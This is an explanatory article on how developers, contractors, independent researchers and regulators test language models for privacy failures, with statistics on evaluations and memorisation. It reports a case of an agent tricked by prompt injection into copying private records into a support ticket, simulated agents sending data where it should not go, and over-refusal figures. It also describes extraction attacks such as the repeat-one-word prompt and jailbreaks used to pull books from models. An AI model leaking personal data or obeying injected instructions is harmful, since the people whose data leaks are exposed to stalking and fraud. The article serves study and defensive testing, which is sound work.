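# Testing language models for privacy failures: in-house and external evaluation and red-teaming

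## What is a privacy failure in a language model, and who tests for it?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, search the web, manage email and ask about illnesses, debts and divorces. Much of the text these systems handle is personal information, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it is secret. A privacy failure happens when a model, or the service that runs it, gives someone personal information that they should not get from it, or lets them work it out. Developers, hired experts, outside researchers and public authorities all look for such failures, and some can see much more of the system than others.

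### Where personal information enters

A developer first collects a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. *Large language models and data protection*, a 2024 explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, describes programs that download news sites, blogs and social media in bulk, including personal details. In training, the developer measures how far the model's predictions are from the words that actually follow in this text, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error, many times over. The developer usually then trains the model further on smaller, selected datasets so that it follows instructions. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

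Using a language model brings in more personal information. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a guide for a European Data Protection Board programme, traces a message through a hosted service. The user types the message into an app, which sends it through the provider's interface to a model on the provider's machines, and the answer returns the same way. The provider may log both and later add them to a training set. Many assistants also store preferences and past conversations in a memory, and the user can connect an email account, a calendar or a folder of documents. Web searches add whatever they return. One answer can therefore draw on training text, current and past conversations, an inbox and web pages.

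How long the logs are kept depends on the provider and the type of account. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, report that in September 2025 Anthropic began training on the conversations of consumers who did not opt out, and keeping those conversations for five years instead of 30 days.

### Five kinds of failure

The best-known failure is the repetition of memorised data. Suppose a parents' group put its contact list, including Maria Keller's mobile number, on a public page. Years later a stranger types the first lines of the list into a chatbot, and the model continues with the number. A model has memorised specific training text if someone can later recover that text from it, and extraction is getting the model to output it. Mireshghallah and Li think the danger is overstated for the web text a model is first trained on, especially for passages that occurred fewer than four times.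 They take it more seriously for the smaller datasets used later, which developers run through the model more often and which commonly include material from users.

A model can also reveal that a record was in its training data without repeating any of it. Suppose a clinic trains a model on letters about its HIV patients. An employer has a copy of a referral letter about one of his staff, which mentions only tiredness and weight loss. He runs it through the model, and the model predicts its wording far more confidently than that of similar letters. The letter was probably in the clinic's files, so he has good reason to believe his employee has HIV. Deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data is called membership inference. Testers can try this attack safely with canaries, unique made-up strings that they plant in the data before training.

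Assistants with access to private accounts can pass information to the wrong recipient. A woman asks her assistant to tell her landlord that she will be at home on Thursday for a repair. The assistant writes that she will be at home because she is on sick leave with depression, which it has taken from her email to her employer. The statement is true and she did give the assistant access to her inbox, but the information has reached someone who had no business with it. (Contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it came from, explains why the employer may have the diagnosis and the landlord may not.)

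That case involved no attacker, but an attacker can cause the same result through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that a model reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. Mireshghallah and Li describe a 2025 case in which a malicious user of a support system used prompt injection on an agent, a model that acts through software tools. The agent had full access to a company's database and copied private records into a support ticket. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy.

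A model can also violate someone's privacy without leaking data, by inferring or assembling facts about them. For example, a man might complain online, under a pseudonym, about a ferry strike, night shifts and the price of parking at the hospital. Someone pastes his posts into a chatbot, which names the island where he lives and suggests that he is a nurse. Or a woman's former partner might ask a model with web search to collect her new employer, her running club's timetable and her daughter's school from four public pages. With these facts together, he can work out where to wait for her. Mireshghallah and Li show a real search in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code, which is a risk because pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

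The service around a model can leak private data even when the model works as intended. For example, a start-up that runs a counselling chatbot might leave its chat logs on a server without a password, where a stranger could read a user's account of his marriage. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok who pressed a button to share conversations unknowingly made more than 370,000 of them searchable on the web. Questioning the model would not have uncovered either problem.

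Mireshghallah and Li also count five categories but define them differently. They separate inference from the assembling of public facts, and they don't give membership inference its own category. They sorted 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of the papers, direct exposure of users' chats for 43.6%, and leakage through agents for 2.0%. Much of the work on direct exposure concerned cryptographic and decentralised techniques that would not have stopped the Grok incident. These figures measure researchers' attention. The claim that this attention is misplaced rests on incidents and argument, because nobody has counted how many people each kind of failure has hurt.

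### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

An evaluation is a test with a fixed set of inputs and a scoring rule. A tester might give every new version of a model the same 500 requests for private home addresses and count the answers that contain a real address. Red-teaming is an open-ended search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. A red-teamer might discover that the model refuses to give someone's address but will fill it in on a delivery label.

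Discoveries of this kind can become evaluations. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for its image generator, DALL-E 3. Staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like those from red-teamers, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused the bad requests or rewrote them acceptably. The paper also lists areas for red-teamers to cover, and its only question under privacy is "Can the models produce or be used to surface private information?" This question covers memorised data and the assembling of facts, but it hardly touches membership inference and leaves out the service's own logs.

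An audit covers the organisation as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. If a company promises to delete chats after 30 days, an auditor would want to see the deletion records and talk to the engineers. But some writers call any structured test of a model an audit, so a reported "audit" may have involved only prompts and answers.

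### Threat models and access

Testers first need a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. An attacker seeking Maria Keller's phone number might be a curious stranger with a free chatbot account, or a data broker who has downloaded the model and can run it millions of times. Even if testers find no leak to the stranger, the broker might still be able to extract the number. Where no one means harm, as with the landlord, testers have to describe an ordinary user and an ordinary task instead.

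Testers also need access to the model. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access gives them the model's weights or internal values, and sometimes its training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides access into finer levels, which the table lists with an example of a privacy test for each.

| Access | What the tester can use | Example of a privacy test |
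|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Ask for a named person's phone number in many different ways |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Compare how confidently the model predicts a suspected training record and similar records |
| White-box | Weights, all internal values, and the ability to train the model further | Look for personal data that a filter on the output would hide |
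| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, details of deployment, in-house test results | Search the training text for a number that the model produced |

Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor with white-box access typically does not get it. The difference matters for privacy because a tester who cannot search the training data may have no way to tell whether a plausible phone number in a model's output was copied from that data or invented.

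Researchers also disagree about how much black-box tests can show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, on the grounds that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that the tester's chosen inputs reveal too small a sample of that behaviour. They add that a black-box tester cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Each position is sound for a different threat model. A filter that reliably blocks phone numbers protects Maria Keller from someone who can only use the chatbot, but not from someone who obtains the model's weights.

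### Who does the testing

In-house testers are the developer's own staff, so they can in principle see the training data, weights, logs and versions of the model that nobody outside the company has used. But the company wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues warn that safety teams can face pressure to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

Contracted testers are outsiders whom the developer selects, pays and gives access to. OpenAI has used outside experts in fields such as law, medicine and the natural sciences for its red-teaming. Its own teams generally set the first priorities, according to Ahmad and colleagues. OpenAI also decides which version the outsiders see, from an early snapshot without safeguards to the finished product, and usually prescribes how they record their findings. Their paper, which describes the company's own programme,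 says that using outside experts reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results.

Independent testers include university groups, journalists and security researchers such as those at Wiz. They choose their own questions and do not need the developer's approval to publish. Most of them use the same public product as everyone else, and those who probe it hard risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

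Regulators are public authorities with legal power over the company. A data protection authority can demand documents and order a remedy, which no other tester can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed, but it does not enforce the law.

"External" can describe anyone in this list except the developer's own staff, so calling evaluators external doesn't establish that they are independent. Outsiders who see non-public material usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms seldom become public, and Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate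 their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Some evaluators meet only part of this definition. For example, a contracted firm may have the weights but be bound by contract to keep its report confidential, and an academic who can publish anything may still depend on free credits that the developer can withdraw.

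Taking part in a joint test does not show that an institute could run one itself. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili, and had staff among the report's authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself, so it is unclear whether its staff could have repeated the test on their own.

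## How does a privacy test differ from a general safety test?

Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs a general safety suite, a set of evaluations covering what the developer's policies forbid, from bomb-making to harassment. Requests for personal data are one of many categories. The suite mainly measures whether the model declines improper requests, but many privacy failures follow a request that looks harmless or happen without any request.

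### How a general suite works

OpenAI (2025) describes a typical safety test suite in the system card for its models o3 and o4-mini. A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes with the model. The suite is a standard set of prompts that request something OpenAI's policy forbids. The model answers each prompt, and a grading program, the autograder, checks the answer against the policy. The score is the share of answers that do not break the policy. If the autograder marks 20 of 1,000 answers as unsafe, the score is 0.98.

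Testers use harmless prompts on sensitive topics to check whether the model refuses too often. One example is a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. o3 complied with 84% of these prompts and o4-mini with 81%.

Autograders make mistakes. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scored 0.868 on hate, down from its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. Applying several policies at once is even harder. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers two models that classify text under written policies, and the better one got every label right in only 46.3% of cases. Its accuracy on any single policy was probably much higher, because one wrong label made the whole case a failure. These models are also not the graders used in the system cards.

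### Personal data as one category

Two of the 13 categories of forbidden content in the o3 and o4-mini system card concern personal data, and both models scored 0.99 or 1 on them. The card's "challenging" set has seven categories, none of which concerns personal data.

Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers an assistant that can browse the web and read connected accounts, called the standard set "relatively saturated". Recent models scored so close to the maximum that the set no longer showed small changes in safety, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing it. Its replacement, the Production Benchmarks, uses harder, more realistic conversations with several rounds of messages. The table compares the personal-data scores on both sets.

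| Model | Prompts | Personal-data score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Standard | 0.96 (highly sensitive), 0.98 (extremely sensitive) |
| o3 | Standard | 1 (highly sensitive), 1 (extremely sensitive) |
| o4-mini | Standard | 1 (highly sensitive), 0.99 (extremely sensitive) |
| ChatGPT agent | Standard | 0.996 (semi-restrictive), 0.988 (restricted) |
| o3 | Production Benchmarks | 0.925 (all privacy categories) |
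| ChatGPT agent | Production Benchmarks | 0.932 (all privacy categories) |

On the harder prompts, o3 went from a perfect score to about 75 unsafe answers per 1,000. ChatGPT agent did slightly better, but its gain of 0.007 over o3 was the smallest in the 11 categories and may be noise. If each model had received a separate random sample, OpenAI would have needed roughly 10,000 prompts per model to distinguish that gain from chance at the usual 95% level. Giving both models the same prompts lowers that number, but OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used beside the scores.

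By April 2026 the row had disappeared. The Production Benchmarks table for GPT-5.5 has nine categories, none of them for personal data, and the surrounding text doesn't explain why. OpenAI may have moved these prompts under another heading, or may still run them without publishing the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, doesn't mention personal data in its discussion of the same benchmarks either, but it does report how often the model leaked data when it worked as an agent.

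Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages but gives only overall rates for single requests. The named category closest to privacy is "tracking and surveillance", which is part of a separate test where another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm. Without added instructions, the new model did worse in that category than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5.

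### Facts that the answer does not contain

A grader can usually recognise bomb-making instructions by reading them. But if a tester asks a chatbot for the mobile number of Maria Keller, the parent whose contact details were on a public web page, and it produces one, the grader can't tell from the reply alone whether the number is real or invented. OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated, or made up an answer, 33% of the time on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. An invented number could still lead to unwanted calls to a stranger, but it would not be a leak of memorised data.

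If Maria's phone number is real, the tester needs to know whether it came from the training text, a web search or the user's own contacts, because each source requires the developer to fix a different part of the system. The tester also needs to know whether Maria is a private person or a plumber who advertises the number on her van. The recipient matters too, because under contextual integrity, another parent in the group may have a reason to have the number that a stranger does not.

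An autograder given only the prompt, the answer and the policy has to infer which details are private and who may have them. It can flag a request that reveals its purpose, such as "find out where my ex lives now", but a polite request for a phone number reads the same whether it comes from a friend or a stalker. Many privacy tests therefore use invented people or canaries, so that the tester knows both in advance.

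### The harmed person is usually not the user

Maria is not part of the conversation in which her number leaks. Victims of harassment and fraud are often absent too, but this absence makes privacy failures especially hard to learn about from users. OpenAI builds one of its factual accuracy tests from conversations that users flagged as containing errors, which works because people notice and dislike wrong answers. But a man who asks for his former partner's address and gets it has no reason to complain, and she doesn't know that the conversation took place.

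Safeguards that rely on the user have a similar gap, because users may be less careful with other people's information than with their own. ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before it sends an email, which gives the user a chance to remove his own bank details. This step gives less protection to a colleague whose illness the user is willing to mention.

Averages can also hide serious privacy failures for individuals. If a test asks for the phone numbers of 300 people and the model has memorised only Maria's, it scores 0.997, which looks excellent, but anyone who asks for Maria's number gets it. A rare failure can matter even more in other categories, since one usable weapon recipe could hurt many people. But rare privacy failures can be harder to find, because testers know which weapons to ask about but may not know whose data the model has memorised.

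### Leaks without a direct request

Even a direct request can succeed if someone words it cleverly. In OpenAI's test of whether models will identify people in photographs, o1 refused every ordinary request but only 77% of the adversarial ones. The newer o3 refused 95% of the adversarial requests.

In other cases the user asks for nothing improper, so the model has nothing to refuse. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent correctly refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks but was less reliable at resisting prompt injections in web pages that aimed to send the user's data elsewhere. It resisted 78% of these attacks when the data was already in the conversation, and 67% when it would have had to fetch the data first. OpenAI tested the model without the monitors, filters and confirmation steps of the finished product, so the leak rates for actual users should be lower.

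Data can also leak without an attacker. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It recorded a 4.3% rate of data exfiltration, meaning that data went somewhere it should not have gone. The rate was 4.5% when the model had a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval. The same kind of policy had reduced the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 14.1% to 8.8%. These figures do not separate personal information from other confidential data.

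A refusal test can also miss memorised data. Researchers extracted training text, including personal details, from ChatGPT by telling it to repeat one word forever, a request that no privacy policy would forbid.

Tools also change the result. OpenAI's o3 answered 59% of the PersonQA questions correctly without web access and 96.6% with it. The improvement is welcome because those questions concern public facts, but the same search ability could help someone collect facts about a private person. OpenAI wrote a separate personal-data test for deep research, its tool for long web investigations. Testing the model without web access would have missed most of what deep research can find.

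### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused every question containing a person's name would get a perfect personal-data score, but it couldn't help a voter find out how her representative voted on a housing bill or a patient check whether a surgeon still has a licence. A rule that allowed every question about public figures would also fail, because it would allow questions about private matters, such as the name of a senator's child's school.

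The published figures are of little use for judging this balance because they combine privacy with other topics. OpenAI gives one over-refusal score for all topics, so the 16% of harmless prompts that o3 did not comply with could include many questions about people or none. Anthropic's results, which are averages over all 16 policy areas, show that a model can become stricter with few extra refusals of harmless requests. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its claude.ai site, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful requests, up from 94.67% without them, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%.

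A privacy test can measure both excessive strictness and excessive looseness by pairing its prompts. One prompt might ask for a member of parliament's office address and the other for the same person's home address. A model that refuses both is too strict, and one that answers both is too loose. A test with only the home address prompt could not detect that a model is too strict.

### What a test with no failures can show

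If a model's true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability that it answers 300 privacy prompts without a failure is (1 − p)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the model would pass the test about one time in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, passing rules out failure rates above about 1% but not lower rates. At 1%, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures.

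For any number of prompts n, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Prompts, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) | Failures per million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 312,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Small tests of this kind appear in system cards. OpenAI manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of mistakenly sharing sensitive data, and it passed all eight. This is a useful check for obvious faults, but a model that fails three such tasks in ten could also pass all eight by luck. In the o3 and o4-mini system card, the extremist propaganda category had only 30 prompts.

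The calculation also assumes that the autograder catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit for 300 prompts doubles to about 2%. The calculation further assumes that the prompts are independent, which they often are not. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions may behave more like ten prompts than 300, and ten prompts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

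OpenAI tested its "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, on 100 simulated inboxes, each with 166 malicious emails that tried to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 emails succeeded. The upper limit on the success rate depends heavily on whether the emails are independent trials. If they are, the limit is about 0.02%. If all the emails in one inbox tend to succeed or fail together, there were only 100 trials and the limit is about 3%. The right figure is probably between the two, but it can't be determined from the number of emails alone.

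### Hard prompts and ordinary use

These limits apply to ordinary use only if the prompts are a random sample of it, and adversarial prompts are chosen because they are hard. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In the harassment category, for example, GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 17.8% of the hard prompts. OpenAI also took conversations with an earlier model that were broadly representative of recent use, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. From these it estimated that about 0.056% of replies might break the harassment policy. The first figure is about 300 times the second, mainly because most people who use a chatbot don't ask it for harassing content.

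This second method is harder to apply to privacy. Once names and addresses are gone from a conversation, a grader can't easily tell whether a reply exposed a real person. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details causes false alarms in another of its tests, for fabricated facts.

A low leak rate in ordinary use also doesn't mean that a model will protect someone from a determined pursuer. If each attempt to get her address has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%. Some security tests now account for repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, estimated for OpenAI that prompt injections would succeed against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios if the attacker had 15 attempts at each, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A privacy tester needs to measure both how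 often ordinary users will cause a leak and how well the model protects a targeted person.

### Why developers still run general suites

General suites are useful for privacy because, once the prompts and the autograder exist, a developer can test each new version cheaply and compare it with the last. If an update made a model start giving out home addresses on request, even an easy set of prompts would probably catch it the same day. Human red-teamers are slower and more expensive, and they rarely repeat exactly the same tests.

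These comparisons find regressions. Anthropic found that, without added instructions, the rate of harmless responses fell from 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1. It traced most of the drop to questions about illegal drugs, where the new model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. A privacy team would want to know about the same habit, such as a model declining to give someone's address and then explaining which public registers to search.

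The comparison only works while the test stays the same. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare scores across system cards. A test suite also can't detect a regression in something it doesn't measure. ChatGPT agent scored slightly higher than o3 on personal-data requests, but it resisted 67% of attacks from web pages containing instructions to fetch and send out private data, down from 75% for Operator o3, an earlier browsing agent.

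## How do testers find personal data that a model has memorised?

To find memorised data, a tester has to get the model to output training text and then show that the output is training text. Testers who have the training data usually run a prefix test. Those without it run a sampling test and look for matches in other sources.

### The prefix test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model has memorised the parents' contact list with Maria Keller's mobile number. A tester finds the list in the training data and gives the model the text leading up to the number, called the prefix. If the model continues with the exact number, she counts it as extracted. She repeats this for thousands of records and reports the share extracted.

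Researchers measure these lengths in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. A common version of the test gives the model a prefix of 50 tokens and checks whether the next 50 it produces match the record. The model usually picks the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. This produces the same output each time, so testers need to run each record only once.

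Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran a prefix test on real personal data. They searched the Pile, a public training dataset, for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). Many strings that look like phone numbers are something else, so they checked the hits by hand and built a test set of 483 genuine items. The research model Pythia-6.9B reproduced 13.6% of them exactly when given up to 80 tokens of the preceding text. The percentages for each type work out to 42 of 214 email addresses, 18 of 127 IP addresses and 6 of 142 phone numbers. Six successes are too few for a precise rate, and if the phone numbers were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

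Partial matches can also reveal personal information. The models reproduced area codes about five times as often as full phone numbers, and an area code can show roughly where someone lives.

The prefix test takes few resources, but it requires the training data, which most developers keep secret, so few outsiders can run it. It also assumes that an attacker already has the text just before the personal data, and someone who has the first lines of the parents' list may well have the rest.

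### The sampling test

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested what an attacker could extract without that head start. They prompted a model with hundreds of millions of five-token snippets from Wikipedia, then searched its output for any stretch of 50 tokens that also appeared word for word in the training data.

They chose 50 tokens to rule out coincidence. When they compared newly written news articles with older training datasets, they found no shared stretch longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled that length to be safe.

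For models with secret training data, testers in one study searched for the models' outputs in a substitute, nine terabytes of text from four public datasets. This method misses any training text that the substitute lacks. In a check of 494 outputs from ChatGPT, the automatic search found memorised text in 70, while a manual web search found it in 150.

Each test finds passages that the other misses. Nasr and colleagues compared them on 16,647 passages from the training data of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model. The prefix test extracted 5,010 passages. The sampling test extracted 2,417, even after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. Both tests extracted 1,799 of the same passages, so sampling missed nearly two-thirds of what the prefix test found, and the prefix test missed about a quarter of what sampling found.

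In a sampling test for personal data, searching the training data also filters out details the model invented. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts only email addresses that occur in the training data. Each run of its experiment prompted the same 6-billion-weight model, officially named GPT-J-6B, 5,000 times with a blank email header. On average, a run produced 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive of a failed energy company's correspondence. The model may still have guessed some of these by combining a common name with a familiar address format.

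### What makes a record easier to extract

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises earlier research, which found that training data is easier to extract when it is repeated more often in the training set, when the model is larger and when the prefix is longer.

Repetition makes memorisation more likely because the developer adjusts the weights again for each copy of a record. If 200 websites copied the parents' list, the developer would adjust the weights for Maria's number 200 times. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) confirmed the effect in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, using phone numbers that occur repeatedly in the Pile. Removing duplicates before training should help, but Nasr and colleagues found that it only slightly reduced the total amount of extractable text in the Pythia models.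 They attribute this to a coarse removal method that left many repeated passages in place.

Larger models have more weights in which to store details, and testers tend to extract more from them. On 10,000 Enron emails, the greedy prefix test extracted 0.76% from a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, 1.3% from one with 2.8 billion and 3.07% from one with 12 billion. Subramani and colleagues saw the same trend for email addresses, but not for phone numbers.

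A longer prefix helps because it narrows down which document the model should continue. The words "call me on" come before many phone numbers, but the first ten lines of the parents' list come before only one. Short prefixes can still work to some extent. With 10 tokens of context, Pythia-6.9B's outputs had an average similarity to the real data of 0.34, on a scale where 1 is an exact copy.

Further training can also make a model reveal memorised data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues on fine-tuning services, which let customers train a developer's model further. They found that access to such a service increased the leakage of personal data memorised in the original training. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore needs to test both the unmodified model and what an attacker could extract by fine-tuning it.

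### One attempt or many

Greedy decoding gives one answer per record, but most chatbots choose at random among the more probable tokens, so the same prompt can give different outputs. An attacker can therefore raise the chance of extracting a record by repeating the prompt. If one sample reproduces the record with probability p, at least one of n independent samples does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

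If each sample had a 1% chance of revealing the leak, a test that drew only one would miss it 99 times out of 100, but 100 samples would more likely than not reveal it.

| Chance of success per sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 16.2% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula also implies that reaching an overall chance of success P takes log(1 − P) / log(1 − p) samples. For a 95% chance of extracting a record with p = 0.01, an attacker needs 299 samples. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in a passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right.

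If testers can see the probability that the model gives to each token, they can multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens instead of drawing all these samples. A model that gives 91% to each of 50 correct tokens has a 0.91^50, or roughly 0.9%, chance of reproducing the whole passage.

The 16.2% in the table comes from a real passage that greedy decoding failed to extract. Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right but ranked the correct next token second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the rest of the text diverged from the passage. With random sampling, the model would reproduce the full passage about once in six attempts.

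Across the 10,000 Enron emails, the greedy test extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. Hayes and colleagues put the maximum with repeated sampling at 9.04% and 16.07%, respectively. But the greedy rate can be too high for an attacker who can make only a few attempts. With Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 169 samples per email before the share of emails almost certain to appear matched the greedy rate. Limiting the number of requests can therefore give real protection.

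Wrong answers may not deter an attacker who can check them. He can call a phone number or try a card number, so one correct answer in a hundred may be all he needs.

### Extraction from ChatGPT and later models

ChatGPT seemed well protected when Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind it, in 2023. OpenAI had trained the model to answer users instead of continuing their text, which interfered with both standard tests. With ordinary sampling prompts, only 0.02% of its output tokens were part of a copied 50-token stretch.

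The researchers then found that the repetitive request described earlier made the model stop giving chat-style replies and produce text resembling web pages, some of it memorised. The model emitted training data at 150 times the earlier rate, and $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 different memorised passages. One contained a real person's email signature with contact details.

The researchers labelled 15,000 outputs for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and checked each candidate against the nine-terabyte collection. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real details. These rates describe outputs produced by the attack, not ordinary conversations.

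The result also exposed a weakness in the prefix test. The researchers gave the chat model the beginnings of 1,000 of the longest passages they had extracted. It completed only 3.5% exactly, although it had already produced all of them. A related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75%. A tester who can use only the finished chatbot may therefore conclude that it has memorised very little, when the chat training is hiding what the underlying model stores.

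The team discovered the flaw on 11 July, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days for a fix before publishing. They considered it safe to publish by then but don't describe what OpenAI changed. Blocking the request would have stopped this attack without removing the memorised text from the weights, so another kind of prompt might still have recovered it.

More recently, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, 2026) tested four commercial models and found that extraction was still possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first needed a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Claude then produced 95.8% of a book in one case, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% before it refused to continue.

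The results show that commercial safeguards could fail, but developers have since released newer models. Famous books are also an easy target because so many copies and quotations exist, so the results don't measure how often testers could extract a phone number that appeared on one web page.

### Could the model have guessed?

Output that matches the training data doesn't prove memorisation, because the model may have copied the answer from the prompt or worked it out from a common pattern. To check for this, a tester can run the same test on similar text that the model never saw. Hayes and colleagues did this with emails from a spam collection. They counted an email as extracted if the model had at least a 90% chance of producing it in 500,000 attempts. 4.4% of the Enron emails in the training data were extracted, compared with 0.3% of the unseen spam emails. But spam is unlike office correspondence,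 so some of that gap may come from the type of text.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared more closely matched texts. They gave the model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. When only the next 10 tokens had to match, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages. The estimated false-positive rate, based on the newer passages, was 1.84%, about 24% of the completion rate. When 50 tokens had to match, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the newer passages was text that was probably in the training data.

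This is a problem for privacy testers because phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens. Cooper and colleagues give a way to set a threshold for text of any length. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of a set of unseen texts, then checks whether the suspected training record scores higher than nearly all of them. With 999 unseen texts and a tolerance of 1% false positives, the record has to beat the tenth-highest score. A record that falls short may still be memorised, because the test doesn't limit how many memorised records it misses.

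A record can also pass this test yet be practically impossible to extract. For one book, the threshold was a probability of about 10^−21 per attempt. At a thousand attempts per second, producing a passage at that threshold would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. By this method, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The 68.5% figure matters mainly to someone with access to the model's internal probabilities, or to a court deciding whether the model itself holds the data.

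### Cues in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that much of the reported leakage of personal data is guesswork. They tested three multilingual models on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, all taken from the models' public training data. For each item, they measured how much of the answer the prompt already revealed.

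Their overlap score is the length of the longest run of characters that the answer shares with the prompt, divided by the length of the answer. For email addresses, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately and ignore endings such as ".com". If the prompt is "name: Maria Keller, email:" and the answer is maria.keller@gmail.com, the prompt contains all 11 letters before the @ sign and four of the five letters in "gmail" (the "mail" in "email"). The overlap is 15/16, or 0.94.

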